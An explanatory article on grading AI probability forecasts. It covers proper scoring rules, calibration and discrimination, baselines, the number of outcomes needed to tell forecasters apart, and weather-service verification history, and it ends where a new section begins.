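# Scoring AI forecasts and stated confidence when single answers cannot be checked

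## How can a prediction be judged when no single answer can be checked?

Forecast verification is the practice of grading predictions against what later happened. The predictions are usually probability forecasts, which state the chance, such as 30%, that a defined event will happen. Weather services developed much of the practice. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau, described the subject as already controversial for more than half a century, and the most common score for such forecasts now carries Brier's name. Forecasting tournaments grade their entrants in much the same way, as do researchers who test AI language models. The usual procedure is to write the forecasts down, wait for the outcomes, and score a large number of forecasts together.

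Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI model how likely each of its 100 suppliers is to deliver late next month. The model answers 30% for one supplier, and that supplier delivers late. The manufacturer cannot tell from this outcome whether 30% was a good estimate, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. An on-time delivery would not have shown this either.

The difficulty of checking single predictions is a commercial problem as well as a logical one. Customers complain or leave when a model writes code that crashes, but nobody notices when it gives a probability of 30% where the evidence supported 60%. The company selling the model therefore has less reason to spend money on improving its probability estimates.

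### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists address this problem by classifying goods according to when buyers learn their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality becomes clear in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. The standard example is car repair, where the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This suggests that patients who can judge the advice get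 different advice.

AI services fit the description of a credence good fairly well. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) points out that customers can see a model's price, interface and speed, but often cannot fully see its reliability or the eventual cost of its errors, even after using it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the same economics to billing. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the customer cannot confirm the count.

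*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested whether a seller's reputation fixes this, using a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller learned which. The experiment switched four conditions on and off: liability (the seller must supply a treatment that works), verifiability (the seller can charge only for what they supplied), reputation (buyers can recognise sellers they have met before) and competition between sellers. Liability made a big difference, but reputation made little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers without liability still frequently supplied treatments that did not work.

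Earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation does raise quality. Buyers in the 2011 experiment also knew only their own history with each seller, so its result is weak evidence about what a public scoreboard would do. The finding on liability is a bigger problem for anyone selling probabilities. A garage can promise that the car will run, but it is hard to see what an AI company could promise about a single 30% forecast, or how a court would decide that it had broken the promise.

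*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a model in which competitive markets for credence goods have no equilibrium free of fraud. Customers in the model lack the expertise to assess the service either before or after buying it. Scoring weakens that assumption for forecasts, because a buyer who keeps and scores enough of them eventually learns something about their quality. Taken together, the forecasts gradually become more like an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge after use.

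### Four ways to be uncheckable

How far this works depends on why the answer resists checking, and people tend to run several different reasons together.

Some predictions can only be checked later. For example, a March forecast that an April delivery will be late can be checked by May. Such forecasts can be graded by delayed scoring, which means recording the forecast now and grading it once the question resolves, or has a known outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard for AI forecasters, but notes that researchers often avoid it because it can take months or years. The usual shortcut is a backtest, which poses questions about past events and tries to restrict the model to what it could have known beforehand.

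Other answers can be checked today, but checking all of them would cost too much. The manufacturer might have its AI read 4,000 supplier contracts and list the ones with a penalty clause for lateness. A lawyer could confirm any single entry in minutes, but paying a lawyer to confirm all of them would defeat the purpose of using the AI. The firm can instead run a sampled audit, in which the lawyer checks a few entries and the firm uses the results to estimate the error rate of the whole list. The entries must be chosen at random, and the AI must have no way of telling which ones the lawyer will check.

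More time and money usually do not make a single probability checkable. On the delivery date, the manufacturer knows everything about that delivery, but the 30% is still neither confirmed nor refuted. One contrary outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The remedy is aggregate scoring, which judges the forecaster on many forecasts together. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a guide to verification for weather services, begins its treatment of probabilities by noting that a single probabilistic forecast is hard to verify, so verifiers work with sets of forecasts.

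Some answers can never be known. Suppose the AI gives a supplier an 80% chance of delivering late, and the manufacturer cancels the order. Waiting, auditing and pooling can't show whether that supplier would have been late, because the delivery never took place. The best the manufacturer can do is look at the AI's record on similar orders that went ahead, and assume that it applies to the cancelled order too.

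A single request can fall under more than one of these headings. The forecast of late delivery is a probability about something that hasn't happened yet, so the manufacturer has to wait for the outcome and pool the forecast with others to judge it. It also has to decide in advance what "late" means. Otherwise, if a supplier ships nine-tenths of an order on the due date and the rest the following Tuesday, people will argue about whether the delivery counts as late.

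### Scores that make honesty pay

Once the outcomes are known, the firm needs a rule that turns forecasts and outcomes into a number, and a poorly chosen rule can distort the forecasts. Brier complained in 1950 that the existing systems could lead weather forecasters to study the scoring formula more than the weather, and to forecast something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that could not have this effect.

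The Brier score, in its modern form, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that a delivery has a 30% chance of being late scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it is late and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it is on time. Forecasts that are always certain and right score 0, those that are always certain and wrong score 1, and those that always say 50% score 0.25. Brier's original version added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double the modern ones.

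To see why the forecaster should be honest, let *q* be the chance the forecaster really believes in and *p* the chance they state. By their own lights, the event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *p*)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *q* and costs *p*². Their expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not contain *p*, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is a square that equals zero only when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 50% to sound cautious raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

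A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect to score better by stating something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if they would expect to score worse by doing so. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give this definition for forecasts of every kind in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the idea became a systematic method in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s, and the statistician Leonard Savage used it in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

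Natural-looking alternatives fail the test, such as scoring the plain gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. The expected score is then *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). For a belief of 30%, this is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0. A forecaster who thinks a delivery has a 30% chance of being late therefore gets the best expected score by saying that it will certainly be on time.

The other proper rule in wide use is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty with natural logarithms, a 30% forecast of a late delivery scores 1.20 if the delivery is late and 0.36 if it is on time. According to LessWrong's *Scoring Rules*, all the scores on the forecasting platform Metaculus are versions of the logarithmic score. The practical difference from the Brier score shows up at the extremes. The largest possible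 Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite, and no later run of good forecasts can repair the average. This is a problem for experimenters who pay volunteers by this rule. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, describes one solution from a 1971 experiment by Robert Winkler, who treated every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty.

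A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster who cares about their expected score no reason to misreport a belief, but the belief can still be poor.

### Three forecasters and a hundred suppliers

Suppose that 30 of the 100 suppliers had delivered late by the end of the month. The manufacturer had bought forecasts from three sources. Forecaster X gave every supplier a 30% chance of being late. Forecaster Y gave 50 suppliers a 10% chance, and 5 of them were late. Y gave the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of them were late. Forecaster Z used the same two groups as Y, but gave the safer group a 0% chance and the riskier group a 60% chance.

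Counting right answers does not distinguish the three services. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as "late" and anything lower as "on time", X gets 70 suppliers right by calling all of them on time. Y also gets 70 right, with 45 in the safe group and 25 in the risky group, and Z's total is 70 too. Paleka and colleagues advise against using accuracy as a main measure because it gives a forecaster no reason to report honest probabilities. Here it would also make the three services look interchangeable to the manufacturer.

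The Brier score does separate X, Y and Z. X's score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Y's 50% forecasts score 0.25 each regardless of outcome, and the 10% forecasts score 0.81 for each of the 5 late suppliers and 0.01 for each of the 45 punctual ones, so Y's average over all 100 is 0.17. Z gets 1 for each of the 5 late suppliers rated at 0%, 0 for the other 45, and 0.16 or 0.36 for each of the 50 riskier suppliers, for an average of 0.18.

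The reasons behind these numbers are more useful than the ranking. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Group together all the forecasts that state the same probability. Let *n* be the size of a group, *p* the probability stated for it, *f* the share of its events that happened, *N* the total number of forecasts and *b* the share of all the events that happened. Then

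$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum n(p-f)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum n(f-b)^2 \;+\; b(1-b).$$

The first part measures failures of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events happen 70% of the time. The second part, which lowers the score and so improves it, measures discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. The last part is the uncertainty of the events themselves. It depends only on how often they happened, and every forecaster facing the same suppliers gets the same value. (Meteorologists call the first two parts reliability and resolution.)

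| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Y: 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Z: 0% and 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 | infinite |

X is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which suppliers to phone. Y is also calibrated, and phoning the 50 suppliers it rates as riskier would reach 25 of the 30 late ones. Z sorts the suppliers as well as Y does but assigns the wrong probabilities to the two groups.

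Z's fault is easier to fix than X's. If the pattern holds, the manufacturer can read Z's 0% as 10% and Z's 60% as 50%, which gives it Y's forecasts. Relabelling can't fix X's forecasts, because X gave everyone the same one. According to the Joint Working Group's guide, recalibration may turn a biased forecast into a good one if the forecast still separates the cases.

Brier's paper contains a real case much like Z's. Across 85 rain forecasts, it rained about 7% of the time when the forecaster gave a chance below 20%, and only half the time when the forecaster gave 80% or more. The forecasts were clearly informative, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

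Until somebody makes that correction, acting on the wrong numbers loses money. Suppose a late delivery costs the manufacturer 10,000 dollars and a backup order that prevents the loss costs 5,500. A backup is then worth buying when the chance of lateness is above 55%. If the manufacturer relies on Z's 60%, it spends 275,000 dollars on fifty backups and prevents 250,000 dollars in losses from 25 late deliveries. With Y's 50%, it would order no backups and be 25,000 dollars better off.

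The logarithmic score penalizes Z much more heavily. Z gave a 0% chance of lateness to five suppliers that were late, so its penalty is infinite. With Winkler's floor of 0.001, the penalty becomes 0.70, which is still worse than X's 0.61, even though X had no information about any individual supplier. The two strictly proper rules disagree about whether Z beats X, but neither is mistaken, because they penalize false certainty by different amounts. A buyer who would cancel all precautions after a 0% forecast probably wants the logarithmic score. The three-way split does not depend on which of the two rules is used, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

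Analysts often check calibration by eye, using a reliability diagram. They sort forecasts into bands (0–5%, 5–15% and so on) and plot how often the events in each band happened against the probability stated. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Y's two points do, while Z's lie above it at the low end and below it at the high end, the pattern expected when a forecaster is too sure in both directions. X's single point is also on the diagonal, so X looks as good as Y if the analyst checks only the distance from the line.

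Paleka and colleagues give a clearer example of the same problem. In a papal conclave with 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everybody else. One of the five front-runners was elected, which is 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster's calibration is worse. The informed forecaster still gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better), because the gain in discrimination outweighs the loss in calibration.

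### Better than what?

Both of those conclave scores look much better than Y's 0.17, even though one of the forecasters knows nothing about cardinals. This is because the uncertainty term is small when events are rare, so a forecaster who always gives the usual frequency already earns a very low Brier score. If only 5% of the manufacturer's suppliers were late, a forecaster who said "5%" every time would score 0.0475.

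Gneiting and Raftery therefore write that raw scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but can't predict the coin-flips, and averages 0.125. Another can't tell which rare events will happen but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster looks clearly better, but a customer worried about rare disasters would want the first.

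Brier scores are also hard to interpret because they are in squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. X gets 54%, Z 58% and Y 59%, and someone who always says 50% gets 50%. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. The paper describes the index as strictly proper, but this does not hold in general. For a single question, the index is 1 minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who believes 30% gets the best expected score by saying 0%.

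The usual solution to the comparison problem is a baseline forecast, a simple forecast that anyone could have made and that a forecaster must beat to show skill. A skill score is the fraction of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed. Against a baseline of 30% for everyone, which scores 0.21, Y's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 19%. Z's is about 14% and X's is zero. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For the Brier skill score, Murphy showed that the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

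Choosing the baseline takes more judgment than calculating the score. The 30% baseline relies on hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand how many suppliers would be late. Brier recognised this problem in 1950, using an example in which it rained on 3 days out of 10. Brier calculated what a forecaster would have scored by relying on a long-run average of 20% instead. Similarly, if 20% of deliveries were late in a typical month, the fair baseline is 20%, which scores 0.22. Against that baseline, X has a little skill, about 5%, for recognising a bad month without being able to say which suppliers would be late. In other fields, the baseline might be the most recent observation or a market price.

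A weak baseline makes every forecaster look more skilled. The Joint Working Group's guide warns that pooling dissimilar cases can mask differences in performance and lead to overestimates of skill, as the supplier example shows. Suppose Y's two groups are the domestic and overseas suppliers, and the manufacturer's own records show that about 10% of domestic deliveries and 50% of overseas deliveries usually run late. The manufacturer could then have produced Y's exact forecasts from its records. Y's forecasts remove about a fifth of the error compared with forecasting 30% for every delivery, but they have no skill compared with forecasts based on those records. The ranking of Y over Z is also uncertain, because 100 outcomes are too few to tell whether a gap of 0.01 reflects a real difference.

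## How many outcomes, and how long a wait, separate a good forecaster from a poor one?

Y's Brier score of 0.17 beat Z's 0.18 on the same 100 suppliers, but luck could have produced a gap that small. The manufacturer can calculate how many deliveries it would need to rule out luck. The number is larger than most people expect, and it grows quickly as the forecasters get closer in skill.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

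Take a set of independent events that each have a true chance *p* of happening. One forecaster states *p*, and a rival states *p* + *d*, so *d* is the rival's error. If *y* is the outcome of one event (1 if it happens, 0 if not), the rival's Brier score on that event is worse by

$$(p+d-y)^2-(p-y)^2 = d^2+2d(p-y).$$

The outcome *y* equals *p* on average, so the last term averages zero and the mean gap is *d*². For an error of 10 percentage points, that is 0.01. On any single event, however, the last term has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it scatters) of 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 30% and an error of 10 points, this is 0.09, about nine times the mean gap that the manufacturer wants to measure.

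Averaging over *n* independent events divides the scatter by √*n*. By the usual convention, a test should find a difference between equally good forecasters only 5% of the time, and should detect a real difference 80% of the time. Both conditions hold when the mean gap is 2.80 times the scatter of the average. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, use the same multiplier for large samples. Setting *d*² equal to 2.80 × 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

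$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of outcomes needed. The table gives results for events with a true chance of 30%. Its last column is for a simpler test that compares one forecaster's stated probability with how often the events happened.

| Error in the stated probability | Outcomes needed to compare two forecasters | Outcomes needed to test one forecaster |
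|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 165 | 40 |
| 10 points | 660 | 165 |
| 5 points | 2,600 | 660 |

For Y and Z, whose forecasts differ by 10 points on every supplier, the formula gives about 530 deliveries. The manufacturer has 100.

Testing one forecaster's stated 50% against a true chance of 30% takes a quarter as many outcomes as using Brier scores to compare that forecaster with one who states 30%. The two forecasters' scores tie if the events happen 40% of the time, so the comparison depends on whether the observed frequency is above or below 40%. The true chance of 30% is 10 points from 40% but 20 points from 50%, and doubling the distance cuts the number of outcomes needed to a quarter.

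The test that needs fewer outcomes detects only errors that run in the same direction across a group of forecasts. X, who gave every supplier 30%, would pass it however many deliveries we checked.

Comparisons between real forecasters can be harder than the table suggests, because both make errors. Suppose the true chance is 30% and two services state 20% and 45%. Their expected scores would be equal if the true chance were 32.5%, only 2.5 points higher. Showing that the first service is better would therefore take about 2,600 outcomes, even though the two forecasts differ by 25 points.

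Simulations and real forecasts are consistent with this arithmetic. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated tournaments between a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true chance, and rivals whose forecasts contained random errors. A rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average got the better score in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

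FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports a similar pattern with actual systems. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's own system led the best single-model competitor by 0.010 on 1,810 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Two strong Claude models differed by only 0.0005 on roughly 1,900 questions, a statistical tie. If that gap is real, confirming it would take around 400,000 questions. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives the company's rule of thumb that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

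Buyers don't always need this much proof. If the manufacturer chooses between a service that correctly says 30% and one that says 40% by comparing their scores on 100 deliveries, the worse service will come out ahead only about 12% of the time. One reader of the Metaculus simulation asked whether differences too small to detect with 100 questions matter. The author replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter. The supplier example supports this, since Z's 10-point errors cost the manufacturer 25,000 dollars on 100 suppliers, and it would need 530 to prove that Z was worse.

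### When a thousand questions count as fifty

The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but one port strike can delay twenty suppliers at once. If questions come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have correlation *r*, the number of outcomes needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises the number of deliveries needed from 660 to about 1,900.

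A correlation of 0.1 between suppliers in the same group is easy to overlook. If each supplier has a 30% chance of being late, one late supplier raises the chance for another in its group to 37%. Adding suppliers to the same group soon adds little information, because a group with this correlation can never be worth more than ten independent questions. The manufacturer learns more from deliveries in different months, regions and industries.

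Forecasting platforms also have to score questions whose answers are related. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers were likely to be correlated, because the virus would either spread to many of the countries or stay contained. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a logically related group of *N* a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Under this formula, 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus acknowledges that the choice of weights is partly subjective, and the choice can affect rankings. One bot in its tournament rose from 13th to 6th when three questions about geomagnetic storms no longer counted in full.

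The papal conclave described by Paleka and colleagues is an extreme case of linked questions. One forecaster gave each of the 100 cardinals the same chance, while a better-informed one gave 10% to each of five front-runners. The uninformed forecaster was better calibrated, and the informed one got a better Brier score only because a front-runner won. If an outsider had won, the informed forecaster would have scored 0.0104 against the other's 0.0099. By the informed forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of that was about one half. Because all 100 questions depend on one election, they provide little more evidence than a single coin toss. It would take about 40 conclaves, spanning several centuries, to show reliably that the informed forecaster was better.

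When questions are linked, evaluators can treat each group of linked questions as one piece of evidence. *EnergyBench* (2026), which compares day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, resamples whole days to estimate the uncertainty in its rankings. It does so because all of a day's contests share the same weather, and a forecaster tends to win or lose them together.

Sikder and Pillutla applied the same principle to public leaderboards for models that predict series of numbers. One of these, GIFT-Eval, has 97 tests from only 28 datasets. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is 6.8 rank places, but neighbouring entries in its top ten are typically only 0.91 places apart. Detecting differences that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. Another leaderboard, BOOM, separates all nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten if its 2,554 series are treated as independent,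 but it separated only five when Sikder and Pillutla grouped the series into 23 domains.

### Rare events and crowded fields

Telling forecasters apart is even harder when events are rare. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. The formula gives a little over 6,100 forecasts, in which only about 120 events would happen. This figure is rough because the formula's assumptions hold less well for rare events. The difference could matter a lot to a buyer. A company insuring against a $1 million loss would value the cover at $20,000 if it believed the 2% forecast, but at only $10,000 if it believed the 1% forecast.

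FutureSearch notes that the Brier score changes little between forecasts of 3% and 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors near zero, but by the same method, it would still take about 5,000 forecasts to separate 2% from 1%.

Comparing more forecasters also requires more outcomes. Suppose the manufacturer tests ten new services against its current one, and all eleven are equally good. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one new service looks significantly better or worse can reach 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per test reduces this risk but requires about 1.7 times as many outcomes.

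### The cost of waiting

Even a buyer with enough questions has to wait for them to resolve. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the waiting rule used by ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the benchmark poses 500 new questions, half from prediction platforms and half generated by software from data series such as share prices and conflict records. A new model joins the leaderboard only 50 days after its first forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5 made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and became eligible on 20 October.

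The institute chose a 50-day wait after studying how stable its rankings were. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark, reports the results. On market questions, the measure of ranking stability levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter at that point stay there. This is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing between neighbouring models would need to wait longer.

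Many questions take far longer than 50 days. The benchmark's July 2024 round included 90 market questions for superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By August 2026, only 57 had resolved. On those, the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035), so they were probably better than the market, but the size of their advantage was still uncertain after two years.

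An AI model may be replaced before its forecasts can be scored. Suppose a bank asks a model for one-year forecasts in January. By the time the bank can score them the following January, the provider may have replaced the model, and the score will describe a product the bank no longer uses. Something similar happened over a much shorter period to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They wrote questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. In between, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which then outscored every other model in the test.

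They could include Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, because they had saved the web research GPT-5 did in October. Gemini 3 Pro made its forecasts from that research, with the October date in its instructions. Saving the evidence lets a buyer try each new model on old questions, but this makes a live test more like a backtest, and the new model may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues add that the period available for clean backtests is shrinking, because developers now train models on information from closer to their release dates and replace them sooner.

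A model's performance can change when the software around it, which controls how it searches and how long it works, is updated. FutureSearch ran GPT-5.5 in two such programs, with the same instructions and questions. The model scored 0.009 better in OpenAI's program, at about four times the cost per forecast. That difference is almost as large as FutureSearch's lead over its best competitor. If a provider changes this software without telling customers, their records of the model's performance could be out of date even though its name is the same.

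### Getting more outcomes sooner

Buyers can shorten the wait by asking about the near future, such as next week's deliveries. A power company can score its price forecasts daily. But near-term questions can test the wrong skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) excludes forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, because they mostly measure access to live information rather than reasoning.

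Performance one month ahead may not predict performance two months ahead. FutureSearch found that two programs running Claude Opus 4.8 tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one program's Brier score was 0.154, while the other stayed between 0.143 and 0.145. Any benchmark that scores questions as they resolve is weighted towards short-term questions in its early years, because its long-term ones are still open.

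Backtests, such as the one in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), avoid the wait. Buyers who prefer live questions need fewer if they put the same ones to every service. Suppose two services forecast different deliveries, all with a true chance of 30%, and one says 30% and the other 40%. Separating them takes about 3,300 deliveries each, compared with 660 if both forecast the same ones. Much of the luck cancels out when the questions are shared, because it affects both scores.

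Buyers could also pool their outcomes. Ten manufacturers that did so after putting the same questions to the same services could reach a verdict in about a tenth of the time. They would have to agree on what counts as late and reveal some information about their suppliers to competitors. The pooled record might also hide a service's poor forecasts for one firm's suppliers if the service does well overall.

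AI agents can now produce many more forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch used them to turn 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 candidate questions about events in the last months of 2025. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcome of each question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further verdict on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed. A human expert took about 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, so resolving them all by hand would have taken more than 300 hours.

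To audit the process, the expert resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled because the necessary data did not exist. From this sample, the researchers estimate that the system resolves about 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%, and that about 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The agents had most trouble with official databases and with obscure events that had not happened, since a lack of news about an obscure event is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

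Recording 5% of outcomes wrongly matters little when the events are fairly common and the forecasters differ widely in skill, but it can ruin the test when events are rare. If the scorekeeper wrongly records 1% of non-events as having happened, events with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen about 2% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 1% will then seem to be giving half the right probability. Adding more questions doesn't fix this, because the same error affects them all.

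Wrongly recorded outcomes also weaken the incentive to be honest. Paleka and colleagues analyse a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded backwards. If that share is 5%, forecasters get the best expected logarithmic score by keeping every forecast between 9% and 91%, whatever they believe.

Machine-written questions can also have correlated outcomes. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 concerned Iran's nuclear programme. Bosse and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates within topics, but two differently worded questions can still depend on the same ceasefire. If the Gaza outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the 121 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

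The paper's confidence intervals treat every question as independent, so they are probably too narrow. One of its main findings is that breaking questions into smaller parts improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions. The abstract calls this improvement significant, but it appeared in only 94.4% of the random resamples, which falls short of the usual 95% standard even before accounting for dependence between questions.

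### Which buyers have enough forecasts?

Suppose a household asks an AI for 20 probabilities a year that it can later check, such as whether the house will sell by June or the boiler will last the winter. By comparing two services, the household would need about 8 years to detect a 20-point error and 33 years to detect a 10-point error. Both are far longer than the life of any current model, so the household has to rely on someone else's scores.

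A mid-sized firm can do much better on routine decisions. With 100 deliveries a month, the manufacturer could detect a 10-point error in about seven months if the deliveries were independent. If they came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it would need about 19 months, and by then the provider may well have changed the model. Even with that correlation, it could detect a 20-point error in about five months, soon enough to replace a bad service. It can't do this for big strategic questions, such as whether a competitor will enter the market, because it might ask only a dozen of them a year.

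Telling a true 2% default rate from a forecast of 1% takes about 6,100 independent forecasts, and a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year makes that many forecasts in about three weeks. But it has to wait a year or more to see who defaults, and the defaults may be correlated because the borrowers share the same economy. With a correlation of only 0.001, a year's 100,000 loans would count as about 990 independent ones, and the bank would need about six years of lending to tell the two rates apart. It can learn sooner whether a service ranks borrowers correctly by risk, because a recession affects safe and risky borrowers alike, though not always to the same degree.

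A public evaluator such as ForecastBench asks every model it tests about 13,000 questions a year, enough to detect fairly small differences between models once the questions resolve. But those questions may not resemble the ones buyers ask. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they examined came from a database of armed conflict and followed one of two templates, such as whether a country would see more of a certain kind of violence than its recent average. The household with the old boiler has to assume that a model's skill at such questions carries over to its own questions.

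## What has routine scoring done for weather forecasts?

Probability forecasts are easier to score for weather than for most subjects. Weather services issue new ones every day for thousands of places, and the outcome of each is known within days. Automated gauges record the rain, so the forecaster doesn't decide what counts as the result. People's reactions to a forecast don't change the weather either, whereas a customer who reacts to a delivery forecast by cancelling the order stops the delivery.

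A seller that issues next-day forecasts for 734 American weather stations makes about 536,000 forecasts in two years. The manufacturer, with 100 deliveries a month, would need 26 months to collect the 2,600 independent outcomes that are enough to detect a 5-point error. Weather verifiers need much less time. The stations produce 2,600 outcomes within four days, but these are not independent, because one storm can bring rain to hundreds of stations at once. If outcomes at the 734 stations had an average correlation of 0.02, one day's outcomes would count as about 47 independent ones, and collecting 2,600 would take about eight weeks.

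### How a weather service checks a chance of rain

The US National Weather Service began adding rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Each forecast usually covers a 12-hour period at one place, and "rain" means at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow. A verifier who saves each forecast as issued and matches it with the gauge reading for the same place and hours can check calibration and calculate a Brier score. The usual baseline forecast is climatology, the normal frequency of rain for the place and season.

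In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. The National Weather Service forecasts in their sample had about 31% less error than the baseline.

The Service also scored its own forecasts. *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, covers temperature and precipitation forecasts from local offices and the national centre between 1973 and 1978. Both improved gradually, although the share of correct precipitation forecasts rose sharply in 1976 and fell back to its 1975 level in 1977. The Service's parent agency, NOAA, now publishes yearly Brier skill scores for its global model in *GEFS Precipitation Scores*, which shows whether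 forecasts for one, three, five or ten days ahead beat climatology.

Scoring shows forecasters which changes help, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement in weather forecasting is due to it. Computers, satellites and models improved over the same decades, and no weather service stopped scoring for long enough to provide a comparison.

### What the commercial forecasters sold

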